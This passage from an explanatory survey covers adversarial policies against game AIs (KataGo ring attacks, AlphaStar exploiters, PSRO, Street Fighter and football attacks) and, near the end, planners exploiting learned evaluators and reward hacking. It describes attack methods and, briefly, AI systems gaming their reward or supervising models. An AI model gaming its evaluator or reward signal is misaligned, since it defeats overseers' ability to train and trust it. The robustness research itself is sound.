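The *atari adversary* started from the same early version of the original adversary as the gift attack. It lures KataGo into a ring held together by *bamboo joints*, which are two pairs of stones separated by two empty points. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner can play on the other. When the ring is nearly out of liberties, the adversary threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects, which uses one of its last liberties, and the adversary captures everything. KataGo could have escaped by capturing one of the many stones the adversary leaves in atari. The original adversary had used a similar trap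 before it specialized in rings.

Training for the *stalling adversary* started from the finished ring adversary. It passes on its first few moves, for reasons nobody has worked out, and then builds a fairly ordinary ring. When the adversary is Black, KataGo could pass in reply and win at once on White's bonus points, but one of its default settings prevents this. *Iterated adversarial training*, the researchers' web page about these games, says that changing the setting defeats the stalling adversary, but that training with the changed setting would probably have produced a different attack.

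At 512 visits, the atari adversary won 81% of games and the stalling adversary 91%. At 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%.

The two adversaries used 600 visits, more than KataGo's 512 at the lower setting. To test whether they won only because they searched more, Tseng and colleagues reduced the adversaries' search while leaving KataGo at 512 visits. The stalling adversary did just as well with 64 visits as with 600, and the atari adversary still won 13% of its games without any search.

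The low win rates at 4,096 visits are harder to interpret. The ninth adversary shows that the defended KataGo has weaknesses at that setting and well above it, but neither of the adversaries that started afresh found a reliable attack. Both had stopped improving by the end of their training, so more training might not have helped. However, the original ring adversary had also made little progress for hundreds of chip-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo with search. The defence seems to have made a strong attack harder to find without removing the weakness.

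### What attacks and defences cost

The table gives the total compute used to train each adversary, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from. The last column compares this with the compute used to train the victim.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Adversary's win rate (KataGo's visits) | Chip-days | Share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | original ring | 97% (4,096) | 2,223 | 10% |
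| May 2023 | retrained ring | 47% (4,096) | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023 | gift | 91% (512) | 1,865 | 6% |
| December 2023 | continuous | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 4,476 | 13% |
| May 2024 | big | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 3,671 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | ninth | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 7,337 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | atari | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 1,401 | 5% |
| After nine rounds | stalling | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 2,434 | 9% |

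Wang and colleagues put the original adversary's share at 14% instead of 10% because their estimate of KataGo's training compute is lower. The shares for the nine-round defence also depend on what is counted. The victim's total includes the compute used to train the first eight adversaries, and without it the ninth adversary's share would be about 33%.

None of the defended networks meets the standard of human robustness, since an amateur who took over from the network at the right moment would almost always find the correct move. Every attack in the table took far less compute to train than its victim. Giving KataGo eight times as much search cut the atari adversary's win rate by 77 percentage points, but sixteen times as much cut the big adversary's by only 19.

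Over all nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 chip-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The fourth round was the most lopsided, with 8 chip-days for defence and 1,195 for attack, although the researchers think they wasted about 420 of the attack chip-days on an unnecessary stage of the curriculum.

KataGo's official defence probably took little compute too. Its main training run used about 18,400 chip-days between December 2022 and May 2024, and a few tenths of a percent of the games began from ring positions. If those games took about as much compute as the others, they used less than 100 chip-days in total.

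These numbers seem to favour the defender, but the defender had to be given each attack first, so defending also includes the effort of finding the attacks.

### Why stopping one attack doesn't stop the rest

A frozen adversary plays much the same strategy in every game. KataGo is already excellent at Go, so it only has to learn to evaluate one kind of position correctly, and the adversary's games provide plenty of examples. The adversary has few other ways to win when that strategy fails.

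Rings in general are a much larger problem. Wu points out that they can differ in size, in whether they have an eye and how big it is, in whether the group inside is alive, dead or unsettled, in how many liberties each group has, and in whether any of those liberties depend on a ko. As a rough illustration, six such features with three possibilities each would give 729 kinds of ring, and nine adversaries that each specialized in one kind would cover nine of them.

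Ordinary races between groups are as varied as large rings, but self-play produces many such races and very few large rings. An adversary adds little variety because it tends to keep using the first kind of ring that wins. The defender has to fix every weakness, since an attacker needs only one.

The ninth adversary provides some evidence that different defences leave similar gaps. It never trained against the December 2023 network, whose developers had used hand-picked positions, but beat that network in 36% of games at 4,096 visits. However, the continuous adversary, which trained against networks from the official run, rarely beat the nine-round version.

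### Could more adversarial training work?

Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more adversarial training, KataGo could require too much compute to exploit. Their retrained adversary needed more compute for each percentage point of win rate than the original one had. The official defence had also used only a tiny share of KataGo's games, so there was room for much more.

Later results give this idea some support. The continuous adversary built almost the same shape inside its ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that adversarial training had left the adversary with fewer options. When KataGo's developers added positions from that adversary to the training data, its win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first set of positions. The nine-round version also did well at 4,096 visits against the adversaries that started afresh.

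The big adversary is evidence in the other direction. The May 2024 network had about 40% more adversarial training than the December 2023 network, including examples from the latest attacks. Yet the big adversary won more often against it than the continuous adversary had against the older network, after about a quarter as much additional training. The researchers suspect that the continuous adversary did worse because its long curriculum slowed it down and it got stuck on a ring shape that was difficult to improve, not because the older network was harder to exploit.

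The main obstacle to training on many more attacks is the compute needed to find them. At the average for the first nine rounds, a hundred rounds would take about 60,000 chip-days, more than the May 2024 network's entire training. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute. One candidate, which FAR AI also mentions in its summary *Beyond the Board*, is *latent adversarial training*. It disturbs a network's internal activations directly during training, so the trainer doesn't have to find games that produce the same failure. Another option is to let the victim keep learning while it is in use, so that the attacker no longer has a frozen network to train against. Neither has been tried on KataGo's rings in these experiments.

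Any such defence would need testing against newly trained adversaries. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests six defences against 432 attack settings each, using other reinforcement-learning tasks and a different kind of learned attack. The most damaging 5% of settings for one defence overlapped little with those for another, so an attacker tuned against one agent may make a different agent look safer than it is.

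No one appears to have published an attack of this kind on a KataGo network released after May 2024, including the new transformers. In May 2024, the developers began releasing a larger convolutional design, which Tseng and colleagues left out because their modified software couldn't run it without further work.

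## StarCraft and later games: training with exploiters in the population

KataGo was already a finished program when researchers retrained it against attacks. Some developers instead train an agent alongside exploiters, which are opponents meant to find its weaknesses. The best-known example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) call their method *league training* in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

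StarCraft is hard for plain self-play because every strategy loses to some other strategy. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that an agent may forget how to beat one kind of army while it learns to beat the next, and so cycle through the same strategies without improving. It may also miss strategies that take a long time to learn. If an agent is good with ground units, its first attempts with aircraft will lose games, and it will stop using them before it learns to use them well. To help with this, every agent in the league started as a copy of a network trained to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. That network already ranked above 84% of players.

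### AlphaStar's league

The league trained 12 networks at the same time and regularly saved frozen copies of them to serve as opponents. After 44 days it had created almost 900 of these frozen players. The 12 networks had three different roles:

- **Main agents** try to beat everyone. There were three, one for each of the game's playable races, and they became the finished AlphaStar.
- **Main exploiters** try to beat the current main agents. There were also three. When one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion training steps, the league saved a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to the network that imitated humans.
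- **League exploiters** look for strategies that no frozen player in the league can beat. There were six, with the same 70% threshold and a limit of 2 billion steps. After each saved copy, the league reset them with a probability of 25%.

A main exploiter is an adversary whose victim keeps learning. It gives the main agents practice against their own weaknesses, so it doesn't need to be a good all-round player. It is repeatedly reset, which makes it search for a new exploit each time, whereas each adversary in the nine-round defence of KataGo continued training from the previous one.

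The step limit restricts which weaknesses an exploiter can find. At the 50,000 steps per second that Vinyals and colleagues report, a main exploiter would reach its limit in about a day, or roughly 2% of the run. The ring adversary had used nearly 5% of KataGo's training compute by the time it won 65% of its games. AlphaStar's exploiters had already learned from human play, but they could still have missed a weakness that takes that much training to exploit.

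The league also took a lot of compute. Nine of the 12 networks were exploiters, and each network trained on 32 of Google's AI chips, so about three quarters of the compute went into finding weaknesses. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which reimplemented the league, found that one training period for the exploiters took more than ten days with the original number of steps. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) proposes a way to train exploiters on less data.

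### Choosing whom to play

Playing all the frozen players equally often would waste many games on opponents that an agent always beats. It would also let the agent ignore a rare exploit, since a single exploiter among 900 players would appear in only one game in 900. The league therefore chooses opponents according to how well the agent does against them. Agent $A$ meets frozen player $B$ with probability

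$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

where the sum covers all the candidate opponents. The usual choice is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly so for larger $p$. Main exploiters and struggling main agents instead use $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about their own strength. Here is how an agent would divide its games among three invented opponents, with $p = 2$:

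| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | Hardest first | Closest in strength first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The main agents played half their games against frozen players chosen in this way and 35% against the current main agents. They played the remaining 15% against past main exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat.

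### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in a smaller setup with one map, one race and at most 10 billion training steps. They began with main agents alone and varied how these chose their opponents:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version (average over training) |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
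| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that lost more than half of its games against at least one earlier version of itself. Adding the past versions that were hardest to beat to its training opponents fixed most of this forgetting without making the agent weaker.

The researchers then added exploiters to the last of these setups:

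| Networks in the league | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Plus main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Plus league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 284 Elo points. On the paper's scale, a lead of that size means winning between two thirds and three quarters of games, which is fewer than it would mean on the usual Elo scale.

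*Relative population performance* compares two leagues. Each league plays the mixture of its frozen players with the best guaranteed result, and the score is the share of games one league can expect to win. Vinyals and colleagues use it to measure exploitability, because a league scores well if it can exploit the other league and is hard to exploit itself.

Both measures probably overstate the benefit of training with exploiters. The opponents in the Elo test included 20 league exploiters from AlphaStar's main training run, so agents that had trained with league exploiters had already faced opponents of that kind. The population score counts a league's exploiters among its players, so part of the increase may come from the exploiters' own wins rather than from more robust main agents. Neither measure involves training a new exploiter against a finished main agent.

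Over the full training run, main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents got better at beating 17 test agents that they had never trained against. Each test agent followed a particular strategy, such as building flying units early.

### Did people find weaknesses?

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on the game's public server in 2019, where it played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part. The program ranked above 99.8% of players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that it won 61 of 90 games against high-ranked opponents.

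Those opponents could not practise against AlphaStar as an attacker would. After players worked out which accounts belonged to the program during an earlier stage of the test, DeepMind stopped that stage and later spread the games over more accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is in repeated play.

Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player, told DeepMind that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". Dave Churchill, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that he thought AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. Neither described a reliable way to beat the finished program.

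Komincz beat a preliminary version of AlphaStar in January 2019, after losing five games to earlier agents. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, says that Komincz exploited the program's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. But this version could see only about one screen of the map at a time, and it had trained for half as long as the agents that beat him. Korzekwa suspects that these handicaps mattered more than any flaw it shared with the earlier agents.

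### The general scheme

League training is related to an older and more general method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It keeps a pool of policies and repeats three steps:

1. Play the policies in the pool against each other and record the average results in a table.
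2. Use the table to choose a mixture, which gives the probability of playing each policy.
3. Freeze the mixture, train a new policy to beat it, and add that policy to the pool.

The third step is the same problem an attacker solves, except that the victim picks one of its policies at random before each game.

Suppose we are playing rock-paper-scissors and the pool contains "always rock" and "always paper". Paper beats rock and ties with itself, so with only these two policies there is never a reason to play rock. The equilibrium mixture is therefore 100% paper. The best response to that mixture is scissors, which wins every game, so "always scissors" joins the pool. Starting from rock alone, the whole process looks like this:

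| Pool | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | always rock | paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | one third each | any | 0 |

The gain in the last column is the mixture's exploitability. It stays at the maximum until the pool contains all three options and then drops to zero. Unlike a learner that replies only to its newest policy, PSRO stops here, because it keeps its old policies and can mix them.

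The result depends on the mixture used in the second step. Giving every policy the same weight turns the method into fictitious play. With rock and paper at 50% each, the best response is paper again, with a gain of 0.5, so that round adds nothing to the pool. Using the equilibrium mixture, as in the table, gives an algorithm called *double oracle*. In a finite two-player game, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium if every best response is exact, but it may have to add every possible strategy first. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that far fewer strategies are enough in many games.

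In a large game, reinforcement learning only approximates the best response. If the training misses a weakness in the mixture, no policy in the pool exploits it, and the mixture can look safe when it isn't. An equilibrium mixture can also leave out some policies entirely, as it left out rock in the second round, so the new policy never learns to play against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the pool a minimum probability.

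According to *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), the main agent in a league such as AlphaStar's tries to beat every member of the population, whereas PSRO concentrates on a subset chosen using game theory.

### Do populations stop new adversaries?

Czempin and Gleave tested a simple population against newly trained adversarial policies. They trained one agent against several opponents, which had the same kind of network and the same goal but started from different random weights. Training alternated between the opponents and the agent, with one side frozen while the other learned. Each policy trained for 25 million time steps. They then froze the agent and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps. Each setting normally had five such agents, with three adversaries trained against each.

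One of the games was laser tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating victims trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to start beating victims trained with 80 opponents. Training with 20, 40 or 60 opponents gave smaller improvements, although the results were noisy.

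Training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much compute as self-play, and it didn't quite double the attacker's work, which is a small gain for that much compute. Czempin and Gleave consider the overhead often tolerable, since a defender may have far more compute than an attacker, or may be able to limit how many games an attacker can play.

The defence also only delayed the attack. With enough training, adversaries beat the population-trained victims on average, while those attacking self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps. The self-play victims therefore looked more robust than the population-trained ones at the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training against self-play victims was unstable. A real attacker could avoid that problem by saving the adversary when it performed best, so the time to the first successful attack seems the fairer comparison.

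In the other game, Simple Push with its channel for meaningless messages, training with two opponents made victims about as robust as training with 4, 8 or 16. Adversaries needed at least as much training as the victim to outperform the victim's training opponents. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to Simple Push having only a handful of broad strategies, while laser tag allows more variation. They expect the number of opponents a defence needs to depend more on the variety of strategies than on the size of the game. Results from two small games can't establish that, but if it's true, defending an agent in a game like Go would need a large population of opponents.

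The opponents in these experiments were not rewarded for differing from one another. A population with dedicated exploiters, like AlphaStar's, might do better even with fewer members.

### Freezing a league agent and attacking it

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested league training and PSRO the way researchers had tested KataGo. The game was Street Fighter II, a one-on-one fighting game, and both players controlled the character Ryu.

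Li and colleagues first trained an agent with PPO in single-player mode against the game's hardest built-in opponent. They used it as the starting point for five methods that train agents against each other. They then took the highest-rated agents from each method, froze them and trained a PPO exploiter against each one until it stopped improving. The table gives separate figures for victims playing on the left and right of the screen, and the win rates are averages over three runs:

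| How the victim trained | Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-player only | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning together | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, at different learning speeds | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

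Almost all of the agents were harder to exploit than the single-player agent, but not by much. An adversary that won 50% of games would reveal no weakness. League training reduced the adversary's win rate from 49 percentage points above that level to 44. PSRO reduced it to 38 points above on the right but only to 47 on the left. Results varied by up to 5 points between runs, so it isn't clear which method is better.

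League training improved ordinary strength far more than resistance to exploiters. On the left side, the league agent was rated 600 points higher than the agent trained with the simplest two-player method, but exploiters beat both almost equally often. Results within the league would also have made the agents seem harder to exploit than they were. At one stage of training that Li and colleagues examined, the main agent on the left beat every opponent in the league except the current main agent on the right.

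Li and colleagues report that people could also beat the agents "rather consistently" with simple strategies, such as staying in a defensive posture and timing low kicks well, even though the agents had learned to block when a human attacked.

These results don't show that AlphaStar itself would lose so badly. The game's built-in opponent was rated 1,395 on the left and 1,541 on the right, above most of the trained agents, so these victims were not expert players. They also learned without human games, which were essential to AlphaStar. In the smaller StarCraft setup, main agents reached a rating of 1,540 with human data but only 149 without it.

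### Methods that aim for an equilibrium

Other methods try to approach an equilibrium without training separate exploiters. *Counterfactual regret minimization* repeatedly adjusts a strategy towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds, and programs based on it have beaten professional poker players. DeepNash uses a different method to approximate an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that Stratego's game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's.

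We can't judge how exploitable these programs are from good match results, as tests with local best response showed for poker programs. There appears to be no published exploitability figure for DeepNash in full-size Stratego.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests that PSRO or DeepNash might discover strategies like the ring attack during training and remove the weakness. It doesn't test either method, and nobody appears to have published a test of PSRO, DeepNash or counterfactual regret minimization on ring-shaped groups in Go. Compute would be a serious obstacle for PSRO, because it needs a new best response in every round and training even one can take a lot of compute, as it did for the ring adversary.

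## What the restriction to legal moves changes

An attacker limited to legal moves looks weak next to one that can edit what the victim sees. To compare them, it helps to write down how a game unfolds. In a game without chance, such as Go, let $a_t$ be the adversary's move on turn $t$ and $b_t$ the victim's reply. The probability of one particular sequence of moves is

$$\prod_t \pi_\alpha(a_t \mid s_t)\;\pi_\nu(b_t \mid s'_t)$$

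where $s_t$ is the position before the adversary's move and $s'_t$ is the position after it. Different attackers control different parts of this product:

| The attacker controls | Effect on the formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the victim's input | replaces $s'_t$ with a false $\tilde s_t$ | noise in a robot's sensor readings |
| inserted moves | dictates some of the victim's moves $b_t$ | extra stones on a Go board |
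| the starting position | picks $s_0$ | where footballers stand at kick-off |
| only its own moves | picks $\pi_\alpha$ | the ring attack on KataGo |

### Editing what the victim sees

Researchers usually limit how much an observation attack can change the victim's input. The false input must satisfy $\lVert \tilde s_t - s'_t \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no number in it may be off by more than $\epsilon$. In its 2026 tests, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* uses one attack that identifies the action that would hurt the victim most, then finds a small disturbance that pushes the victim towards it. An attacker limited to legal moves can't influence the victim's next action so directly.

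Defences against these attacks are incomplete. The paper tested six on simulated robots, with 2,328 trained attackers per agent. Its own method had the best worst-case results on all three main tasks, but under the most damaging attack its agents lost 14% of their reward at running, 40% at hopping and 53% at walking. The scores of agents trained with another defence fell from about 6,400 points to 185 on the walking task.

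Looking ahead gives little protection against such an attacker, because a search that starts from a false position plans for the wrong situation.

### Adding moves that nobody chose

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded Go games and added one or two "meaningless" stones. A stone counts as meaningless if playing it is worth about as much as passing:

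$$|V(s) - V(F(s,a))| \le 0.1$$

Here $F(s,a)$ is position $s$ with the stone $a$ added and the same player to move, and $V$ is KataGo's estimate of the winning chance with 800 visits. The researchers also placed the stones only inside territory that one player already controlled, so that people could easily check that the added stones didn't matter.

They counted two kinds of success. A *value attack* makes the program's estimate of its winning chances wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A *policy attack* makes it choose a move that costs at least that much. In both cases the program had to be roughly right before the stones were added. The table shows how often the researchers found a successful attack somewhere in a game, using 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and up to two added stones:

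| KataGo's visits | Value attack | Policy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

Three amateur players then looked at 100 examples from all the experiments and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. When the program had used search, they could confirm that its new move was a mistake in only 70% of cases.

Wang and colleagues call these inputs unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, which after the change imply that KataGo has just chosen to waste a turn. Even a single added stone has this effect, because either KataGo played it or KataGo passed and its opponent played it. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who could dictate the victim's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

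An experiment by Lan and colleagues supports the point about history. They noticed that the network relied too heavily on the last move, so they averaged its outputs over the real order of moves and a rearranged one. The success rate of one-stone policy attacks on the network alone then fell from 84% of games to 58%. This suggests that part of the weakness comes from how the network uses the move history, and in a real game KataGo itself would have to waste the turn. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't systematically guide a program into the positions they found.

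### Choosing where the game starts

Football is a middle case. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called MADRID and used it on TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to control ten outfield players in a simulated match. The attacker chooses where the ball and 20 players start, and then a weaker program plays briefly against TiZero. These opponents were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots.

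Counting goals against TiZero would mostly turn up positions where any team would score. MADRID instead looks for starting positions $\theta$ with high regret:

$$V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

The first term is the average result of the weaker program $\pi_R$ against TiZero ($\pi_T$), and the second is TiZero's result when it plays the same side. A goal scored counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0. If both programs score from a position, the regret of that position is 0. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and, for each opponent, stores the position with the highest regret found with the ball in each area. It then repeatedly takes a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly, and keeps the new version if its regret is higher.

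TiZero was stronger than all of these opponents from random starting positions, but they scored against it about 70% of the time from the positions that MADRID found. TiZero shot into its own goal, passed to clearly offside players, and took shots from narrow angles. Luck may have raised the 70% figure somewhat, since each regret estimate came from four runs and the search kept the highest estimates.

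Unlike the altered Go positions, these failures don't depend on a false history. But a real opponent can't arrange both teams at will, so it's unclear how many of the positions could come up in a match. An opponent could probably exploit one weakness from an ordinary kick-off. TiZero's players always sprint, and they struggled to stop an opponent who ran slowly with the ball.

### Getting there by legal moves

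An attacker with none of these powers has to rely on the victim to play into a bad position. This is easier if the victim is frozen, because it tends to reply similarly each time a position comes up. Suppose a trap needs 20 particular replies. If the victim gives each one 90% of the time, the trap works in 12% of games. If the adversary finds a route where each reply has a probability of 99%, it works in 82%. The adversary can also change course when the victim makes an unexpected move, so it rarely depends on one exact sequence.

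Training on whole games finds such routes. The adversary's value network can rate a move highly even if it looks wasted at move 20, because the victim's usual replies turn it into a trap by move 180. In the ring attack, KataGo itself places every stone of the ring, and most of those moves would be sensible if it could judge the ring's safety correctly.

The adversary wins few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, even though they misjudge rings just as badly, which suggests that it depends heavily on predictable replies. An adversary can also use legal moves to control part of the victim's input, which may have helped more against the sumo humanoids than against the ants.

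### What the attacker gives up

An adversary restricted to legal moves can't exploit some weaknesses. For example, KataGo's 2022 network misjudges the positions in the gift attack, but the gift adversary apparently can't lead the network into those positions. A different adversary might manage it, so this shows only that a network can have a weakness without being open to a particular attack.

A victim that looks ahead is also harder to trick with legal moves. Its search starts from the true position and follows the real rules, so it can find a trap that takes only a few moves, such as the early pass. The attacker therefore has to set deeper traps against a victim that searches more, as the ring adversary did. An attacker who falsifies the input, by contrast, can mislead the search from its first step.

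Finally, the attacker needs practice. Lan and colleagues needed none and could search each recorded game directly for a position that fooled the program, but the ring adversary played about a million games against a frozen copy of KataGo whose network it could query. A developer can make this difficult by keeping the weights private, limiting the number of games or changing the model often. These measures don't protect against people who learn the weakness from game records, as Kellin Pelrine did.

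### From adversaries to planners

Some AI safety researchers worry about a related problem that needs no opponent. Suppose an AI system chooses between plans by asking a *learned evaluator*, a trained network that scores how good each plan is. The system can't tamper with the evaluator and can only take actions that are actually available to it. The argument that it could still go wrong has four steps:

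1. The evaluator gives some bad plans high scores.
2. Some of those plans use only available actions.
3. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan tends to pick one whose score is too high, and the error tends to grow as it considers more plans.
4. The planner may therefore choose a bad plan that the evaluator rates as excellent.

The third step is a statistical effect called the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose all plans are equally good, and the evaluator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans is overrated by 1.5 on average, the best-looking of 1,000 by 3.2, and the best-looking of a million by 4.9.

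But an overrated plan can still be good. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 above average, and about half of that is true value. The third step leads to the fourth only if the evaluator also makes some very large errors on plans the planner can reach.

The cases in Go are evidence of such errors. KataGo's value network estimated its winning chances at above 99% in games it was about to lose, and an adversary found these positions using only legal moves. So the first two steps hold for at least one very strong evaluator, and restricting the adversary to legal moves didn't remove the errors.

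### A test without an opponent

More direct evidence comes from robots that plan with a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of a sequence of actions. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), Tian, Wen and Li studied planners that look for actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. In each of 30 rounds, the main planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best scores and generates 300 similar ones. The researchers carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it really worked.

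In a task where an agent has to get past a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, although the plans' predicted results kept improving. The planner's final plan failed on 52% of the problems that it had solved at some point. When the researchers limited every action to the range in the model's training data, this share fell to 37%. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, the same limit left the share unchanged at 16%. Those failures came from combinations of individually normal actions, much as the ring attack consists of individually legal moves.

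The wall result is less general than it seems because the search exploited a specific fault in the training data. The agent's recorded position changed by only half as much as the images showed, and the usual measure of the model's accuracy had not revealed this. After the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plans failed on only 5% of the problems solved earlier, and the success rate rose to 82%.

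Not every planner has this problem. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems solved earlier, but in the other six it failed on at most 8%. Replanning partway through a task also recovered many of the losses.

The search method also matters. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two planners in a maze. One sampled many plans, and the other repeatedly adjusted a single plan in whatever direction most improved its score. The planner that adjusted a single plan came to predict much better results than it achieved, while the sampling planner showed almost no gap. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that gradual adjustment leads more easily into states unlike those in the training data.

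### How far the comparison holds

The adversary was rewarded for actual wins against one victim, so training pushed it towards that victim's real mistakes. A planner gets no reward for finding an evaluator's mistakes, and may run into them only because they raise a plan's score. This difference considerably weakens the argument if it is about how often planners fail. A 97% win rate shows what a long, dedicated search can find, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary planner would choose a terrible plan.

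The difference is smaller if developers train an AI system to get high scores from the evaluator, because the evaluator then takes the place of the frozen victim. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a "helper" model that supervises it if the helper provides its training signal, and less likely if the helper's output has little to do with the main system's goal, as with a tool that inspects the main system's internal workings. The risk also grows with the main system's abilities and computing resources. Something similar already happens outside games. NIST, the US standards agency, describes *reward hacking*, in which training leads a model to an unintended solution that earns a high reward.

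Developers can respond by collecting human judgments of the system's latest behaviour and retraining the evaluator on them. Each exploit then becomes a training example, and the main drawback may be that people have to provide more judgments. This resembles the repeated retraining of KataGo, which worked against known attacks but left it vulnerable to new ones. The people judging must also be able to recognize a bad result, which is easy when a ring of stones is captured and harder when a plan is too complicated to check.

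A second difference is that the games are mostly zero-sum, so the adversary gains whenever the victim errs. A planner and its evaluator are normally parts of one system, and nobody benefits if it fails. This narrows the argument, because we shouldn't expect anyone to lead the planner step by step into a trap. The argument still applies, though, because picking the option with the highest score can favour errors without any hostile intent. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested had no opponent.

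The most serious difference concerns self-play. KataGo is itself a planner with a learned evaluator. Its tree search looks for legal moves that lead to positions its value network rates highly. It played tens of millions of training games this way without exposing the ring weakness, which is good evidence that even a strong search may not soon find its evaluator's worst errors.

The way KataGo uses its estimates may explain why. An error leads a planner to choose a bad plan only if it makes that plan look better than the good alternatives. When KataGo already estimates a 99% chance of winning, overestimating a ring's safety can't raise that figure much, so the error does little to steer it toward building rings. The error mostly does harm later, after an opponent has put a ring in danger, when KataGo misses the danger and rates a move elsewhere slightly higher than the move that would save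 the ring.

A planner in another setting might have an evaluator that badly overrates some easily reached result, as the wall model did. KataGo's value network also kept learning from how games ended during self-play, a safeguard that a planner with a frozen evaluator lacks. The self-play evidence therefore weakens a general prediction of failure, but it is less reassuring about systems that search hard against an evaluator that is never corrected.

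### Is this just good preparation?

Another objection is that Pelrine's wins over KataGo were ordinary preparation with unusually good help from a computer. Chess players use computers to find flaws in a rival's favourite opening, and nobody says that the computer won the game.

That fairly describes how he won, and the weakness is still real. But preparation against a strong human usually yields an advantage that takes skill to turn into a win, whereas the trained adversary beats KataGo and loses to novices. A human rival would also stop playing the faulty opening after a few losses, while a frozen program can lose the same way every time. The objection therefore mainly shows that the result depends on an opponent that doesn't learn between games.

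### Was KataGo ever superhuman?

If amateurs can beat KataGo by following a recipe, whether it was ever superhuman depends partly on what the word means. KataGo is far stronger than any person in ordinary games, which is what its rating measures. But if "superhuman" means that no person can reliably beat it, the version that Pelrine played wasn't superhuman, and years of match results had not revealed this. On either definition, we can't tell from a high rating how a program will do against someone who has studied it.

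The objection is stronger against claims about understanding. KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring, which suggests that it could play normal games well without a general grasp of when a group is safe.

### Are Go programs unusually fragile?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Go has a combination of features found in few other tasks: a single group of stones can decide the game, the group's safety can depend on stones all over the board, and the attacker gets more than a hundred moves to prepare.

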